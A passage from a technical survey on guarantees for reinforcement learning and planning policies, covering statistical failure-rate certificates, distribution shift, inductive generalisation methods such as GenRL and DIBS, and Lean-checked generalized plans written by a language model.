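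The certificate for Curcio and colleagues' Humanoid policy allows 10 failures in 1,000 runs, and it covers only the simulator's usual starting states and runs of limited length. This is much weaker than their claim that the policy never falls, regardless of its initial state.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the final test as the only one. If each of 20 tests had a 1% chance of accepting a bad policy, the chance that at least one did so could reach 18%. In practice the gap is probably harmless. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 successes in a row, and a policy with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 0.005% chance of achieving that. Even after 200 tests, the total chance of accepting such a policy would be below 1%.

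### Combining guarantees for parts of a task

A long task may consist of parts that a builder can train and test separately. If a delivery robot has to cross 10 rooms, and the policy for each room passes all of its 1,000 tests, then each policy's failure rate is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence. The failure rates add up to at most 4.6%, but the chances that each bound is wrong also add up, so the overall confidence is only 90%. Raising it to 99% requires 99.9% confidence for each room, which increases the total bound to 6.9%.

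This sum is valid only if the tests start from the states in which the robot actually enters each room. Suppose a room has 100 possible entry points and the policy fails from one of them. Tests from random entry points show a failure rate of 1%, but if the policy for the previous room always leaves the robot at that one point, the combined plan fails every time.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, address this problem for environments where the map of rooms is known but the rooms' inner workings are not. For each exit direction, they train a policy together with a simplified model of the rooms. A planner then uses the models' predictions to choose an exit in every room. They prove that the guarantees for the separate policies carry over to the whole plan, provided that training in each room covers the states the plan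 will visit there and that the model of how the robot enters rooms is accurate.

The theorem bounds the difference between the predicted and the true value of the plan. The value is the probability of success, with a success after n steps counting as 0.99^n. For a single policy, the average difference is at most 99 times the model's transition loss, which measures how inaccurately the model predicts the next state. In the video game Doom, the upper bounds on this loss were between 0.32 and 0.48. Even a bound of 0.32 allows an error of more than 31, and since the value lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee rules out no possible error. The loss would have to be about 0.001 to limit the error to 0.1.

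The experimental results are more encouraging than the bounds. In an eight-room Doom map with eight opponents, the plan reached its goal in 89% of runs, and its predicted value of 0.242 was close to the measured 0.234. But in one nine-room grid world, the predicted value was 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010. Delgrange and colleagues have shown what a composed guarantee requires, but their learned models are not yet accurate enough to provide a useful one.

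### When deployment differs from the samples

Entering a room from an untested door is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions sampled and those met in use. Distribution shift affects each guarantee in this section differently.

| Guarantee | What the builder samples | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests and program length | Environments | The machines wear out |
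| PAC-Bayes control | Obstacle courses or objects | Obstacles stand closer together |
| Scenario approach | Trajectories of fixed length | Most starts come from a corner that was rarely sampled |
| Unknown parameters | Days or other settings | Samples from summer, use in winter |
| SMC-ES | Starts and disturbances in a simulator | The real robot moves differently |
| Composed plan | States within each room | Another policy leads to a different entrance |

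A bound on the failure rate can be adjusted for a limited shift in the distribution. Let t be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the failure rate is at most 0.46% before the shift, it is at most 0.46% + t afterwards. For example, if up to 5% of a company's robots go to a new kind of site and the rest work in the sampled conditions, t is at most 5% and the bound is about 5.5%. Alternatively, if no event becomes more than c times as likely, the bound is 0.46% multiplied by c, which is 4.6% for c = 10.

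Both calculations require a limit on the shift, which can't be estimated from the original samples. It could be estimated from samples of the new conditions, but a builder who has those can test the policy on them directly. The limit therefore has to come from other knowledge, such as the number of robots going to new sites. Majumdar and colleagues extend their method to cover test environments drawn from a different distribution, but a builder who uses such an extension must justify the amount of shift it allows.

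Curcio and colleagues instead add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, with a standard deviation of 1%. This lowers the certified Humanoid reward from 12,240 to 10,978. The new certificate covers this kind of noise, but not a motor that always pushes 5% too weakly. The team has not yet tried the policies on physical robots.

A proof over all states in a model can also fail when conditions change, but it shows in advance how much they can change. Suppose the proportional policy keeps 1,000 drifting systems safe, all with growth factors between 1.1 and 1.3. These tests give a failure bound of 0.46%, but they don't reveal the limit in the earlier safety proof, which allows factors up to 1.7. An engineer who knows this limit can measure the factor regularly and stop the machines before wear pushes it above 1.7.

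## Learning a rule from small instances and applying it to larger ones

The bounds in the previous section hold only for environments drawn from the same distribution as the samples. A builder may also want a policy that works on tasks larger than any in the training set. A robot that has learned to move four boxes should be able to move forty, because each box needs much the same movements. Researchers call this inductive generalisation, meaning success on larger or later members of a task family after training on the first few. It is possible only if the solutions follow a repeating pattern and the learner finds that pattern.

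### A loop for leaving a parking space

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, used the example of a car parked between two others. The car can drive straight out if it has plenty of room, but in a tight space it has to go forwards and backwards several times. How many times depends on the room available.

Their policy is a state machine with a few modes. Each mode has its own rule for choosing an action, and switching conditions determine when to change mode. In the policy they learned for parking, each mode uses a constant speed and steering angle.

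| Mode | Speed | Steering angle | Switching conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forwards and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | To mode 2 when the car in front is within 0.31 m; to mode 3 when x ≤ −1.13 |
| 2: backwards and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | To mode 1 when the car behind is within 0.33 m |
| 3: forwards and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | Stop when θ ≤ 1.58 |

Here x is the car's sideways position, and θ is its direction in radians, so the car stops when it is roughly parallel to the lane.

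Suppose the car must move 1.2 m sideways. If each cycle of modes 1 and 2 gains 0.4 m, the car needs three cycles. In a tighter space that allows only 0.1 m per cycle, it needs twelve, so a fixed list of actions with three cycles would fail. The state machine continues until x is low enough, so it can repeat the cycle more times than it did in training.

This only works while each repetition makes progress. If the total free space in front of and behind the car is less than 0.64 m (0.31 + 0.33), the car is always too close to one of its neighbours. It would then switch between modes 1 and 2 at almost every step and barely move. Because the policy is readable, a user can correct this by hand. For example, Inala and colleagues show that lowering both distances to 0.1 m makes the car use more of the available space.

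### How the teacher adapts to the student

State machines are difficult to train directly because a small change in a switching condition can alter everything that follows. Inala and colleagues instead use a teacher and a student. The teacher, which is not a neural network, uses the environment model to calculate a plan for each of several starting states. Each plan is a list of actions and their durations. The student is the state machine, which has to reproduce all these plans with a few modes.

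A teacher that only looked for good plans could create a representation gap, for example by leaving one parking space in two moves and another in five, with a different steering angle each time. The teacher therefore chooses the plan with the highest value of

100 × reward + ln(probability that the student would produce this plan)

The reward is zero for a safe plan that reaches the goal, and negative otherwise. Suppose two plans have a reward of zero, and the student would produce the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.001. Their scores are −2.3 and −6.9, so the teacher picks the first. A plan with a reward of −0.1 scores at most −10, even if the student is certain to produce it. The teacher therefore favours plans the student is likely to produce, but only if choosing them doesn't reduce the reward by much.

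The student then groups the parts of the plans into modes. It estimates the probability that each part came from each mode, sets each mode's action to the average of the parts weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. For instance, if two parts with speeds of 2.2 and 2.6 clearly belong to mode 1, its speed becomes 2.4. For the switching conditions, the student searches each observation in turn for the threshold that best reproduces the teacher's timing.

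The teacher then calculates new plans that suit the improved student. In one example with two starting states, the teacher's plans had a reward of zero throughout. The student's rewards rose from −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

### The original experiments

Inala and colleagues tested their state machines on six tasks against neural policies trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured the share of 1,000 runs that were safe and reached the goal.

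| Task | Training conditions | Test conditions | State machine in the test | Did the PPO network generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Cars 12 to 13.5 m apart | 11 to 12 m apart | All runs succeeded | No |
| Quadcopter, visible obstacles | 40 m course | 80 m course | Some late collisions | No |
| Quadcopter, unseen regular obstacles | 60 m course | 120 m course | Some late collisions | No |
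| Cart-pole | 5 seconds, pole length 0.5 | 300 seconds, pole length 1 | All runs succeeded | No |
| Pendulum | 1 to 1.5 kg | 1.5 to 5 kg | All runs succeeded | Yes |
| Swimming robot | Segments of length 1 | Segments of length 0.75 | All runs succeeded | Yes |

The network failed on the tasks that required more repetitions or a longer run, but it generalised when only a mass or a length changed, and on two further tasks that changed the masses of a double pendulum or the power of a car. This fits the explanation that the loop is what helps. PPO networks with memory often did badly even in training and generalised worse than the ordinary ones, so memory alone wasn't enough. State machines trained without a teacher also did badly in training.

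More varied training did not solve the network's problem with parking. As Inala and colleagues added tighter spaces to the training set, the network's test performance rose at first and then fell, because the network no longer did well even on the training tasks.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the teacher had the exact environment model, while PPO learned from trials with a reward that the researchers had to design by hand. The results also depend on how well the researchers set up the networks. Rajabpour and colleagues re-ran the parking experiment in 2025, as described in a later section.

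The method is meant for policies with few modes, and none of these needed more than four. Four modes have 12 possible switches between them, so there are 2^12, or 4,096, ways to choose which switches to include. With ten modes, there are 90 possible switches and 2^90 ways to choose among them.

### Predicting the weights of the next policy

GenRL, the 2025 method by Subramanian and colleagues, produces a different neural policy for each task, whereas a state machine applies the same program to every task. It works on inductive task families, in which an update rule turns each task into the next. If the tasks change in a regular way, the policies may too, so GenRL learns a policy generator that takes a task's number and returns the network weights for that task.

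To get from one task to the next, the generator changes each weight w to

w' = κ₁w + κ₀

where each weight has its own coefficients κ₁ and κ₀. The method allows polynomials of higher degree, but all the reported experiments use this linear form.

For example, suppose the drifting system, x' = 1.2x + a, has to settle at x = n in task n. The policy a = −0.7x + 0.5n achieves this by halving the distance to n at each step. From one task to the next, the first weight stays at −0.7 and the second rises by 0.5. A generator with κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = 0 for the first weight, and κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = 0.5 for the second, therefore solves every task in the family.

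Small errors in the coefficients have a larger effect as the task number grows. If κ₁ for the first weight is 1.01 instead of 1, the system settles at 2.88 in task 3, which might count as a success. In task 20, it settles at 15.3.

GenRL trains the policy for task 0 by ordinary reinforcement learning and then finds the coefficients by random search. At each step, it generates a policy for every training task, runs them all, and combines their rewards, giving the most weight to the worst result. If a task has several stages, GenRL learns a separate generator for each. Where there is a choice of routes, it also learns a rule that chooses one based on the task's number.

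A task counts as solved if the policy succeeds in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. The table gives the median over five training runs.

| Task family | Training tasks | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start and goal both shift | 6 | Up to 99 |
| Start shifts, with an obstacle in the way | 6 | 22 |
| Five places to visit in order | 6 | 5 |
| Choice between two routes | 6 | 7 |
| Pendulum with changing physical properties | 6 | 20 |
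| Cart-pole with changing physical properties | 6 | 14 |

Inala and colleagues' state machines did adequately on the first family but failed when the path had to change in more complex ways. VariBAD, a method that trains an agent to adapt to new tasks, was competitive when there was only one place to visit but much worse with five. None of the other methods generalised meaningfully on the choice of routes.

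In a task where a robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks, GenRL trained on the top four and was tested on the rest. It did about as well as VariBAD and another leading method, HER, but needed only about 10,000 training steps, compared with 100,000 for VariBAD and over a million for HER.

These are good results for six training tasks, but most don't extend far beyond those tasks. Solving five or seven more tasks in a potentially infinite family is weak evidence that the generator has found the underlying rule. A policy may also fail in almost one run in ten on a task counted as "solved."

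### Fitting the generator to separate teachers

GenRL becomes less stable as the number of training tasks grows, because the search relies on rewards from policies that are still poor, and a change that helps one task may harm another. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, May 2026) proposes a remedy called DIBS. It first trains a separate neural teacher for each training task, using any reinforcement learning algorithm. It then adjusts the coefficients until the generated policies choose nearly the same actions as the teachers.

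Good teachers are not enough, because two networks can compute the same policy with very different weights. In the section on verifying networks, two units computed the proportional policy:

a = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x)

Suppose the teachers for tasks 0 and 2 both use this policy, but with the two units in opposite order. A generator that interpolates linearly between their weights will set every weight to zero for task 1. That network always outputs 0, and the drift grows.

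DIBS reduces this problem by penalising the squared distance between each teacher's weights and the previous teacher's during training. In a test with a simulated drone, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with the penalty and 3 without it.

As with DAgger, states from the teacher's successful runs are not enough for the comparison. DIBS therefore collects states from several sources and trains a filter to remove those where the teacher's actions are likely unreliable.

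Across all the benchmarks, DIBS's success rate on unseen tasks was 6.19 times that of GenRL and about three times that of the best of the other methods. A single network trained to imitate all the teachers did well on the training tasks but generalised poorly, so the generator accounts for much of the improvement.

However, the training set always includes the first and last tasks, so the unseen tasks lie between them. The results therefore show that DIBS policies can work on these intermediate tasks, but not that they work on tasks larger than those in the training set. Anyone who follows this procedure must also be able to train a teacher for the largest task, which may be the hardest.

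### Solving small instances exactly

If there is an exact environment model, the builder can start from solutions that are known to be optimal. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, consider models with adjustable numbers, such as the number of computers on a network. Each choice of numbers gives an instance with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. The number of states can grow very quickly. If each computer can be in 10 states, three computers have 1,000 combinations and twenty have 10^20. The method has three steps:

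1. Choose one or more small instances and calculate an optimal policy for each with Storm, the model checker mentioned earlier.
2. Record the optimal action in every state that these policies can reach, apart from the goal.
3. Fit a single decision tree to all the records, and use it on larger instances.

Azeem and colleagues give the example of a row of k blocks. In each block, the policy must first move from position 0 to position 1 and then leave. Leaving the last block leads to the goal, but leaving any other leads to a dead end half the time. They solved the instance with one block and obtained a decision tree with a single test, which chooses to move on from position 0 and to leave from position 1. This policy is optimal for every k, although the best possible chance of success falls from 100% with one block to 0.2% with ten. The method copies the decisions because they can stay the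 same when the probabilities change.

The actions must keep the same meaning in every instance. In a standard example, philosophers sit around a table and share forks with their neighbours. If the actions are numbered, action 3 means "the first philosopher eats" when there are three philosophers, and "the fourth philosopher thinks" when there are more. Azeem and colleagues avoid this by giving each action a unique name.

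They tested the trees in 21 cases, each combining a model, a requirement and a number to increase. The table compares some of the results with the known optimum and with a policy that picks every action at random.

| Requirement | Solved instances | New instance | Optimum | Tree | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers eat (maximise) | 4 philosophers | 21 philosophers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
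| Some station sends its message (minimise) | 2 and 3 stations | 5 stations | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| All stations send their messages (maximise) | 2 and 3 stations | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mars rovers, more values of n (maximise) | n = 1 | n = 21,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No result |
| Mars rovers, different probability x (maximise) | x = 0.01 | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 | No result |
| Pac-Man crashes (minimise) | 5 steps | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 |

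Azeem and colleagues count 13 of the 21 cases as near-optimal. This count overstates what the trees learned, since random actions did almost as well in at least 7 of those 13. The case with five stations and a minimum of 0.21 is better evidence of learning, because the tree matched the optimum and random actions were far from it.

The failures have understandable causes. A policy that gets every station's message through has to consider all the stations, but a tree learned from two and three stations has no tests on the fourth or fifth. Even with three stations, an instance it had been fitted to, the tree achieved only 0.52 against an optimum of 0.86. Changing x in the rover model alters the transition probabilities, but the tree can test only the state. In Pac-Man, a strategy for surviving 5 steps is not enough to survive 200.

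Azeem and colleagues also tried several sets of small instances and checked the resulting trees on larger ones before choosing a set. Anyone who chooses a set this way should reserve other larger instances for a final test.

With this method, one can often calculate exactly how well the tree does on a large instance. The tree fixes every action, so only chance remains, and evaluating the tree is much easier than finding the best policy. With 34 philosophers, Storm could not find the optimum within an hour, but it took about two seconds to calculate that the tree succeeds with probability 1, which makes the tree optimal for that instance.

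### A family whose first three members mislead

None of these methods proves that a policy works on every member of a family. Inala and colleagues tested their state machines on sampled starts, and the evidence for GenRL and DIBS also comes from test runs. Subramanian, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, describes using certificates to correct the generator as a longer-term goal. So far, certificates have been used only to score the results. A calculation for a decision tree is exact, but it covers only one instance.

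A pattern that holds for early tasks can fail for later ones, as GenRL's choice of routes shows. The agent should pass through one region on its way to the goal in tasks 0 to 4, and through a different region from task 5 onwards. GenRL found the switch, but only because its training tasks included some from both ranges, since tasks 0 to 4 alone contain no evidence of it.

All the methods in this section generalise incorrectly on an even simpler family of tasks. A robot starts on square 0 of a ring of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6 clockwise, and must reach the goal within three steps. The goal is square 1 in task 1 and moves one square further clockwise with each new task.

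| Task | Steps clockwise | Steps anticlockwise | Route that meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | Clockwise |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Clockwise |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Clockwise |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Anticlockwise |

The first three tasks suggest the rule "go clockwise until you reach the goal". A state machine can express this rule with one mode, a policy generator can leave its weights unchanged, and a decision tree needs only one leaf. Each policy is perfect on the first three tasks and fails on the fourth, even though the update rule never changes.

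Training on more tasks helps only if they include the switch. For any number N, on a ring of 2N + 1 squares with a deadline of N steps, always going clockwise solves the first N tasks and fails on task N + 1. So no fixed number of solved tasks is enough to guarantee, for every family, that a policy will solve the rest.

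## Proving that a policy solves every instance of a task family

A proof that treats task size as a variable can cover every task in a family, which solving the first few tasks can't guarantee. Researchers have taken such proofs furthest in generalized planning, a branch of AI that looks for one program or policy that solves every problem of a given kind.

### One program for a whole domain

A planning domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions that can change them. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects. An instance adds a set of objects, an initial state and a goal. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the usual notation for domains and instances.

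In Spanner, a standard planning domain, a man walks from a shed along a one-way path to a gate, where he must tighten some loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each can tighten only one nut. An ordinary planner takes one instance, say with two spanners and two nuts, and searches for a plan. A generalized plan is a program that takes any instance and returns a plan for it. For Spanner, the program can return a plan in which the man picks up every spanner on the way and uses a different one for each nut.

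A generalized plan is complete if it solves every instance in the intended set. Tests cannot establish this when the set is infinite. Suppose a faulty program for the Spanner domain picks up at most one spanner at each location. It passes every test in which no location has more than one spanner, however long the path, but fails when there are two nuts and the only two spanners are in the same place.

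In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write generalized plans in Python for 17 domains. The model first wrote a strategy in pseudocode, then turned it into a program, and corrected both using six small instances. The best setting solved 82% of the test instances on average. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test instance.

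The researchers then analysed these perfect programs by hand and concluded that the programs solve every instance the domains' generators can produce. The Ferry programs, for example, can transport any number of cars, as long as no car starts on the ferry and the goal doesn't specify where the ferry ends up. Most of the programs loop over the goals and achieve each in turn, so a larger instance only needs more repetitions. But an expert has to repeat this analysis for every new program, and no machine checks it for mistakes.

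### Abstractions that carry over to every instance

Earlier attempts to automate such proofs covered only limited types of problems. In 2010, Hu and Levesque identified a narrow class of "one-dimensional" problems for which logical reasoning can find complete plans.

Another approach replaces the domain with a simpler model that counts objects instead of naming them. Suppose a robot has to remove all the blocks stacked on top of block A. The simpler model records only the number n of blocks above A and whether the robot is holding a block. If the robot's hand is empty and n is above zero, "pick up" fills the hand and lowers n by one. "Put aside" empties the hand. Alternating the two actions brings n to zero, however tall the tower is.

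This solution carries over to real towers if the model is sound, meaning roughly that the robot can always carry out the model's actions and that those actions have the stated effects. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) explains that if the model's initial states and goals also match those of the instances, any policy that solves the simple model solves every instance.

Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, checked soundness with the constraint solver Z3. To confirm that "pick up" lowers n by one, for instance, Z3 must prove that exactly one block stops being above A. It verified models for seven small domains in 4 to 10 seconds each. However, people had to supply facts that hold in every reachable state, and Cui and colleagues wrote four of the seven models by hand. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for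 Generalized Planning* (2025) automatically generates a model that is guaranteed to be sound, but only for domains with "baggable types", roughly those whose objects are similar enough to be counted rather than named individually.

### Plans and proofs written in Lean

These methods have proved completeness only in simple cases, such as package delivery with a single vehicle. In September 2026, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, went much further by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write both the program and its proof. They used Lean, the proof assistant that Cao and colleagues used for control certificates. The method has four steps:

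1. A conversion program, which involves no language model, translates the domain from PDDL into Lean. Objects become whole numbers, and each kind of fact becomes a function that returns true or false. Each action becomes a precondition and a rule for updating the state.
2. The language model receives this translation and a strategy in pseudocode. It writes a function, called "solve", that takes an initial state and a goal and returns a list of actions. Lean checks that the code is well formed, and a separate validator checks the plans it returns for six small instances. If either check fails, the model tries again.
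3. The language model writes a proof that "solve" is complete. If Lean reports an error, the model receives the message and revises the proof.
4. The kernel, the part of Lean that does the checking, accepts or rejects the finished proof.

The theorem is that, for every initial state and goal that meet the domain's constraints, each action in the returned list is permitted when it is executed, and the state after the last action satisfies the goal. It therefore covers progress as well as safety, for any number of objects.

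As in Cao and colleagues' system, the language model can't change the theorem or add assumptions. The software also rejects code that changes how Lean reads later code, and it rebuilds and rechecks the whole file at the end. These checks do not cover the conversion program. Stein and colleagues argue on paper, not in Lean, that it preserves the meaning of the PDDL, so a bug in the program could still make a valid proof apply to the wrong domain. The steel-rolling audit had a translation fault of this kind.

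The language model wrote working programs for all 13 domains and proved 12 of them complete. The table shows some of the results.

| Domain | How the model wrote the proof | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Definitions and lemmas it wrote | Time for program and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | All at once | 3 | 9 | 9 min |
| Ferry | All at once | 3 | 7 | 12 min |
| Logistics | All at once | 3 | 46 | 20 min |
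| Miconic | In parts | 11 | 27 | 25 min |
| Blocksworld | In parts | 24 | 42 | 30 min |
| Spanner | In parts | 36 | 46 | 49 min |
| Rovers | In parts | 45 | 66 | 54 min |
| Transport | In parts | No proof | – | – |

For seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and succeeded within four attempts. For the other six, it responded that a complete proof was too complex. The researchers then asked for an outline with some lemmas left unproved, and the model filled in and repaired the missing proofs one at a time. This worked for all six except Transport. The study does not report the cost of using the model.

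The Transport program may still be correct, even though it has no proof. It solved every easy and medium instance from a 2023 planning competition, and in 2025 the researchers found by hand that a Python program for the same domain was complete. For Rovers, none of the 2025 programs solved more than 60% of the test instances, but there is now a program with a proof.

The success rate of 12 out of 13 is partly due to the choice of domains. Stein and colleagues took 13 of the 17 domains from 2025. They left out one because it was nearly a duplicate, one because language models struggle to find any general plan for it, and two because it is hard to state which instances are solvable. The domains are also well known. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's programs solved an average of 76% of the instances in seven domains, and did equally well when the researchers gave everything new but meaningful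 names. The average fell to 35% with names such as "action_1". A builder with an unfamiliar domain may therefore have less success, although any proof the kernel accepts is just as valid.

### The Spanner proof as an induction

Suppose an instance has S spanners and N nuts, with S ≥ N. We can prove that the Spanner program works by using induction twice, once for the walk and once for the nuts.

For the walk, we show that whenever the man leaves a location, he carries every spanner that lay there or earlier on the path. This is true at the shed because the program makes him pick up any spanners there before he leaves. If it is true at one location, he arrives at the next with all the spanners so far and picks up any that lie there before moving on. He therefore reaches the gate with all S spanners.

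The proof must also show that he reaches the gate. The program limits the number of walking steps to the number of objects in the instance. This is always enough, because each location is an object and the path never revisits one.

At the gate, tightening a nut uses up one spanner. After k nuts, the man has S − k usable spanners, and N − k nuts are still loose. Since S is at least N, he always has a usable spanner for each loose nut, so after N steps every nut is tight.

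This argument needs the constraint that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Without it, an instance could have one spanner and two nuts. Such an instance has no solution, because after the first nut the man has no usable spanner and one nut is still loose. The program skips any nut for which it can't find a spanner, so it would return a plan in which every action is permitted but the goal isn't met. The theorem would then be false, and Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof.

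The constraint that the locations form a single line is different, because it excludes some instances that do have solutions. Suppose the path forks, with one branch leading to the gate and the other to a dead end. The program always takes the linked location that comes first in its list of objects. If that location is on the dead-end branch, the man can't go back. A better program would look ahead and choose the branch that leads to the gate, so a builder whose paths fork needs a new program as well as a new proof.

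### What people still have to supply

The user has to describe the domain in PDDL and write the constraints on its instances. Stein and colleagues based theirs on the instance generators and example problems. As with any specification, the user may leave out a constraint or exclude too many instances. In the worst case, the constraints contradict each other, so no instance meets them all and the theorem is trivially true of any program. The user can rule this out by checking that some known instances meet the constraints.

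The user also supplies state invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout, such as "every nut is either tightened or loose". The language model could in principle derive these from the constraints and the actions, but supplying them makes the proof easier. A wrong invariant can't produce a false proof, because the model has to prove in Lean that every action preserves the invariants. If an invariant is false in some initial state, the guarantee doesn't cover that instance.

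Stein and colleagues describe everything else as fully automated, but they also started from the 2025 strategies, which they checked and revised where necessary before the language model turned them into programs. The study is therefore better evidence that a language model can prove that a good strategy is complete than that it can find one.

The setting is also much easier than most reinforcement learning problems. The effects of every action are known exactly and never depend on chance, and the state is a list of true or false facts. If each attempt to pick up a spanner failed 1% of the time, then in a task with four spanners and four nuts, all four attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. The program fixes its list of actions in advance, so after a failed attempt the man would walk on without the spanner. The Lean theorem doesn't cover this case, and a proof that did would need a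 different environment model and probably a program that reacts to what happens.

### General policies learned by policy gradient

Reinforcement learning can also produce policies for planning domains. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained neural policies on small instances and tested them on larger ones. (This work is three years old, so it may not reflect the best current networks.)

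The policy chooses the next state instead of an action, because the list of actions changes with the objects. A graph neural network scores each possible next state. It keeps 64 numbers for every object and updates them in 30 rounds. In each round, it updates an object's numbers using those of the objects that appear with it in a true fact, such as "spanner 1 is at location 2". The same weights therefore work for any number of objects.

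Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's weights directly to lower its expected cost. In the version used here, called actor–critic, the network also estimates V(s), the number of steps from state s to the goal. After a move from s to s', training calculates

1 + V(s') − V(s)

leaving out a small discount for later steps. If V falls from 10 to 8, the result is −1, which means that the move made more progress than expected, and training makes it more likely. A positive result makes the move less likely.

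One version of the method considered every possible next state during training. In tests, its policy always moved to the most probable state it hadn't yet visited. It solved 193 of 220 instances, including every instance in six of the ten domains. The other four had these results:

| Domain | Instances solved | Cause, according to the researchers | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 8 of 22 | The network can't express a necessary distinction, and shortest plans are too hard to find | All solved |
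| Grid | 11 of 14 | The same two causes | No result reported |
| Reward | 12 of 15 | The nearest reward can be too far away for 30 rounds | No result reported |
| Spanner | 15 of 22 | Training included too few dead ends | All solved |

In Logistics, a policy has to distinguish packages that are already in their destination city from those that aren't. Suppose two identical cities each contain a truck carrying one package. In one case, each package's destination is in the city it is already in, so the trucks can deliver both. In the other, the destinations are swapped and both packages have to fly. Either way, each city contains a truck carrying a package and a destination for a package. The network passes information only between objects that share a fact, so it computes the same values in both cases and can't distinguish a city whose package belongs there from one whose package has to leave.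 More training doesn't help, because these networks can express only logical properties that need at most two variables, and this one needs three.

The other cause is a conflict between optimality and generality. A fairly simple policy can solve every Logistics instance, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large instances. Training to minimise the number of steps pushes the network towards shortest plans, and what it learns from small instances may not extend to large ones.

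Ståhlberg and colleagues tested both explanations on Logistics. They first added to each state a fact that indicates whether a package is in the right city. The policy then solved 91% of the instances, but its plans were about 4.5 times as long as the shortest ones. They also changed the aim of training from minimising steps to reaching the goal without cycling. With both changes, the policy solved every instance, and its plans were 11% longer than the shortest.

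This is good evidence for the explanation in Logistics, but the explanation remains a conjecture for Grid. The conflict with optimality doesn't always cause failure. Finding shortest plans is also NP-hard in Blocksworld, yet the policy solved every instance there, to the researchers' surprise.

In Spanner, the policy failed on instances with more nuts or spanners than it had seen in training. These failures were unrelated to either limit. Training instances had at most 4 nuts, while test instances had up to 12. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates of V with exact calculations during training, the new policy solved all 22 test instances.

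Even a perfect score of this kind does not prove that the policy solves every instance. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that the policy would do so if it always moved to a state with a lower V and V were zero only at goals. This condition resembles the one for a Lyapunov function. But the verifiers described earlier check a network for a fixed number of inputs, and here the number of inputs grows with the number of objects. A proof for every instance would need an argument about the weights that holds for any number of objects, and the study does not attempt one.

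## Testing whether programs generalise better than networks

The graph networks in the previous section solved planning problems larger than any they had trained on, although they are not programs. This casts some doubt on the common claim that programmatic policies cope better than neural ones with conditions that differ from those in training ("out-of-distribution" conditions). Whether the claim is true matters to a builder because, outside the conditions that a proof covers, they can rely only on how such policies usually behave.

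### Why programs might have an advantage

One reason is that a program can contain a loop, which repeats as often as the task requires. In the Karel grid world, a robot can climb a staircase by repeating the same four actions until it reaches the marker at the top. Trivedi and colleagues found programs for this task on a 12 × 12 grid. These programs worked just as well on a 100 × 100 grid, where a network with memory scored zero.

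Another reason is that a small program uses few inputs. The racing program for acceleration described earlier reads only 2 of the 29 sensors, so the readings from the other 27 cannot affect its output. A network normally uses all its inputs, and Rajabpour and colleagues note that it may learn to rely on some that match the right action in training only by coincidence.

Networks can have both advantages too. A policy that chooses an action at every step already runs in a loop, and an engineer can give a network fewer inputs. A comparison can show that programs generalise better because of their form only if programs and networks get the same information and the same chance to learn.

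Recent studies still leave out this comparison. *Code to Control* tests programs on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. A language model wrote three programs for the standard game, and the researchers ran them unmodified on eight variants, such as ones with stronger gravity or faster pipes. All three programs survived the full 20,000 steps on four of the variants. Where a program failed, adjusting its constants often helped, but not when gravity was reversed. A network also learned the standard game, but the study reports no results for it on the variants. The programs are robust, but they may be no more robust than the network. *EliteTable* (2026), another study of program search, acknowledges that matched comparisons with neural training are still needed.

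### The re-examination of 2025

Rajabpour and colleagues revisited three influential comparisons that had favoured programs and added one of their own. The table lists what each experiment did and did not hold equal.

| Experiment | Equal for programs and networks | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Sensors and tracks | Reward; three programs from 2018 against 45 new networks |
| Grid worlds | Perceptions, tasks and grid sizes | Networks also receive their last action; programs from 2021 against networks tuned in 2025 |
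| Parking | Range of parking spaces | Source of the training signal; 30 programs against 15 networks |
| Sparse maze | Maze sizes and score | Access to the map; one program against 30 networks |

### Racing with a more cautious reward

In the 2018 experiments with the racing simulator TORCS, the networks drove faster than the programs on the training tracks but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the cause. A network that has learned to take an easy track at full speed may never have learned to slow down for a sharp turn. They therefore trained new networks with a more cautious reward. At each step the car earns

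V(β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

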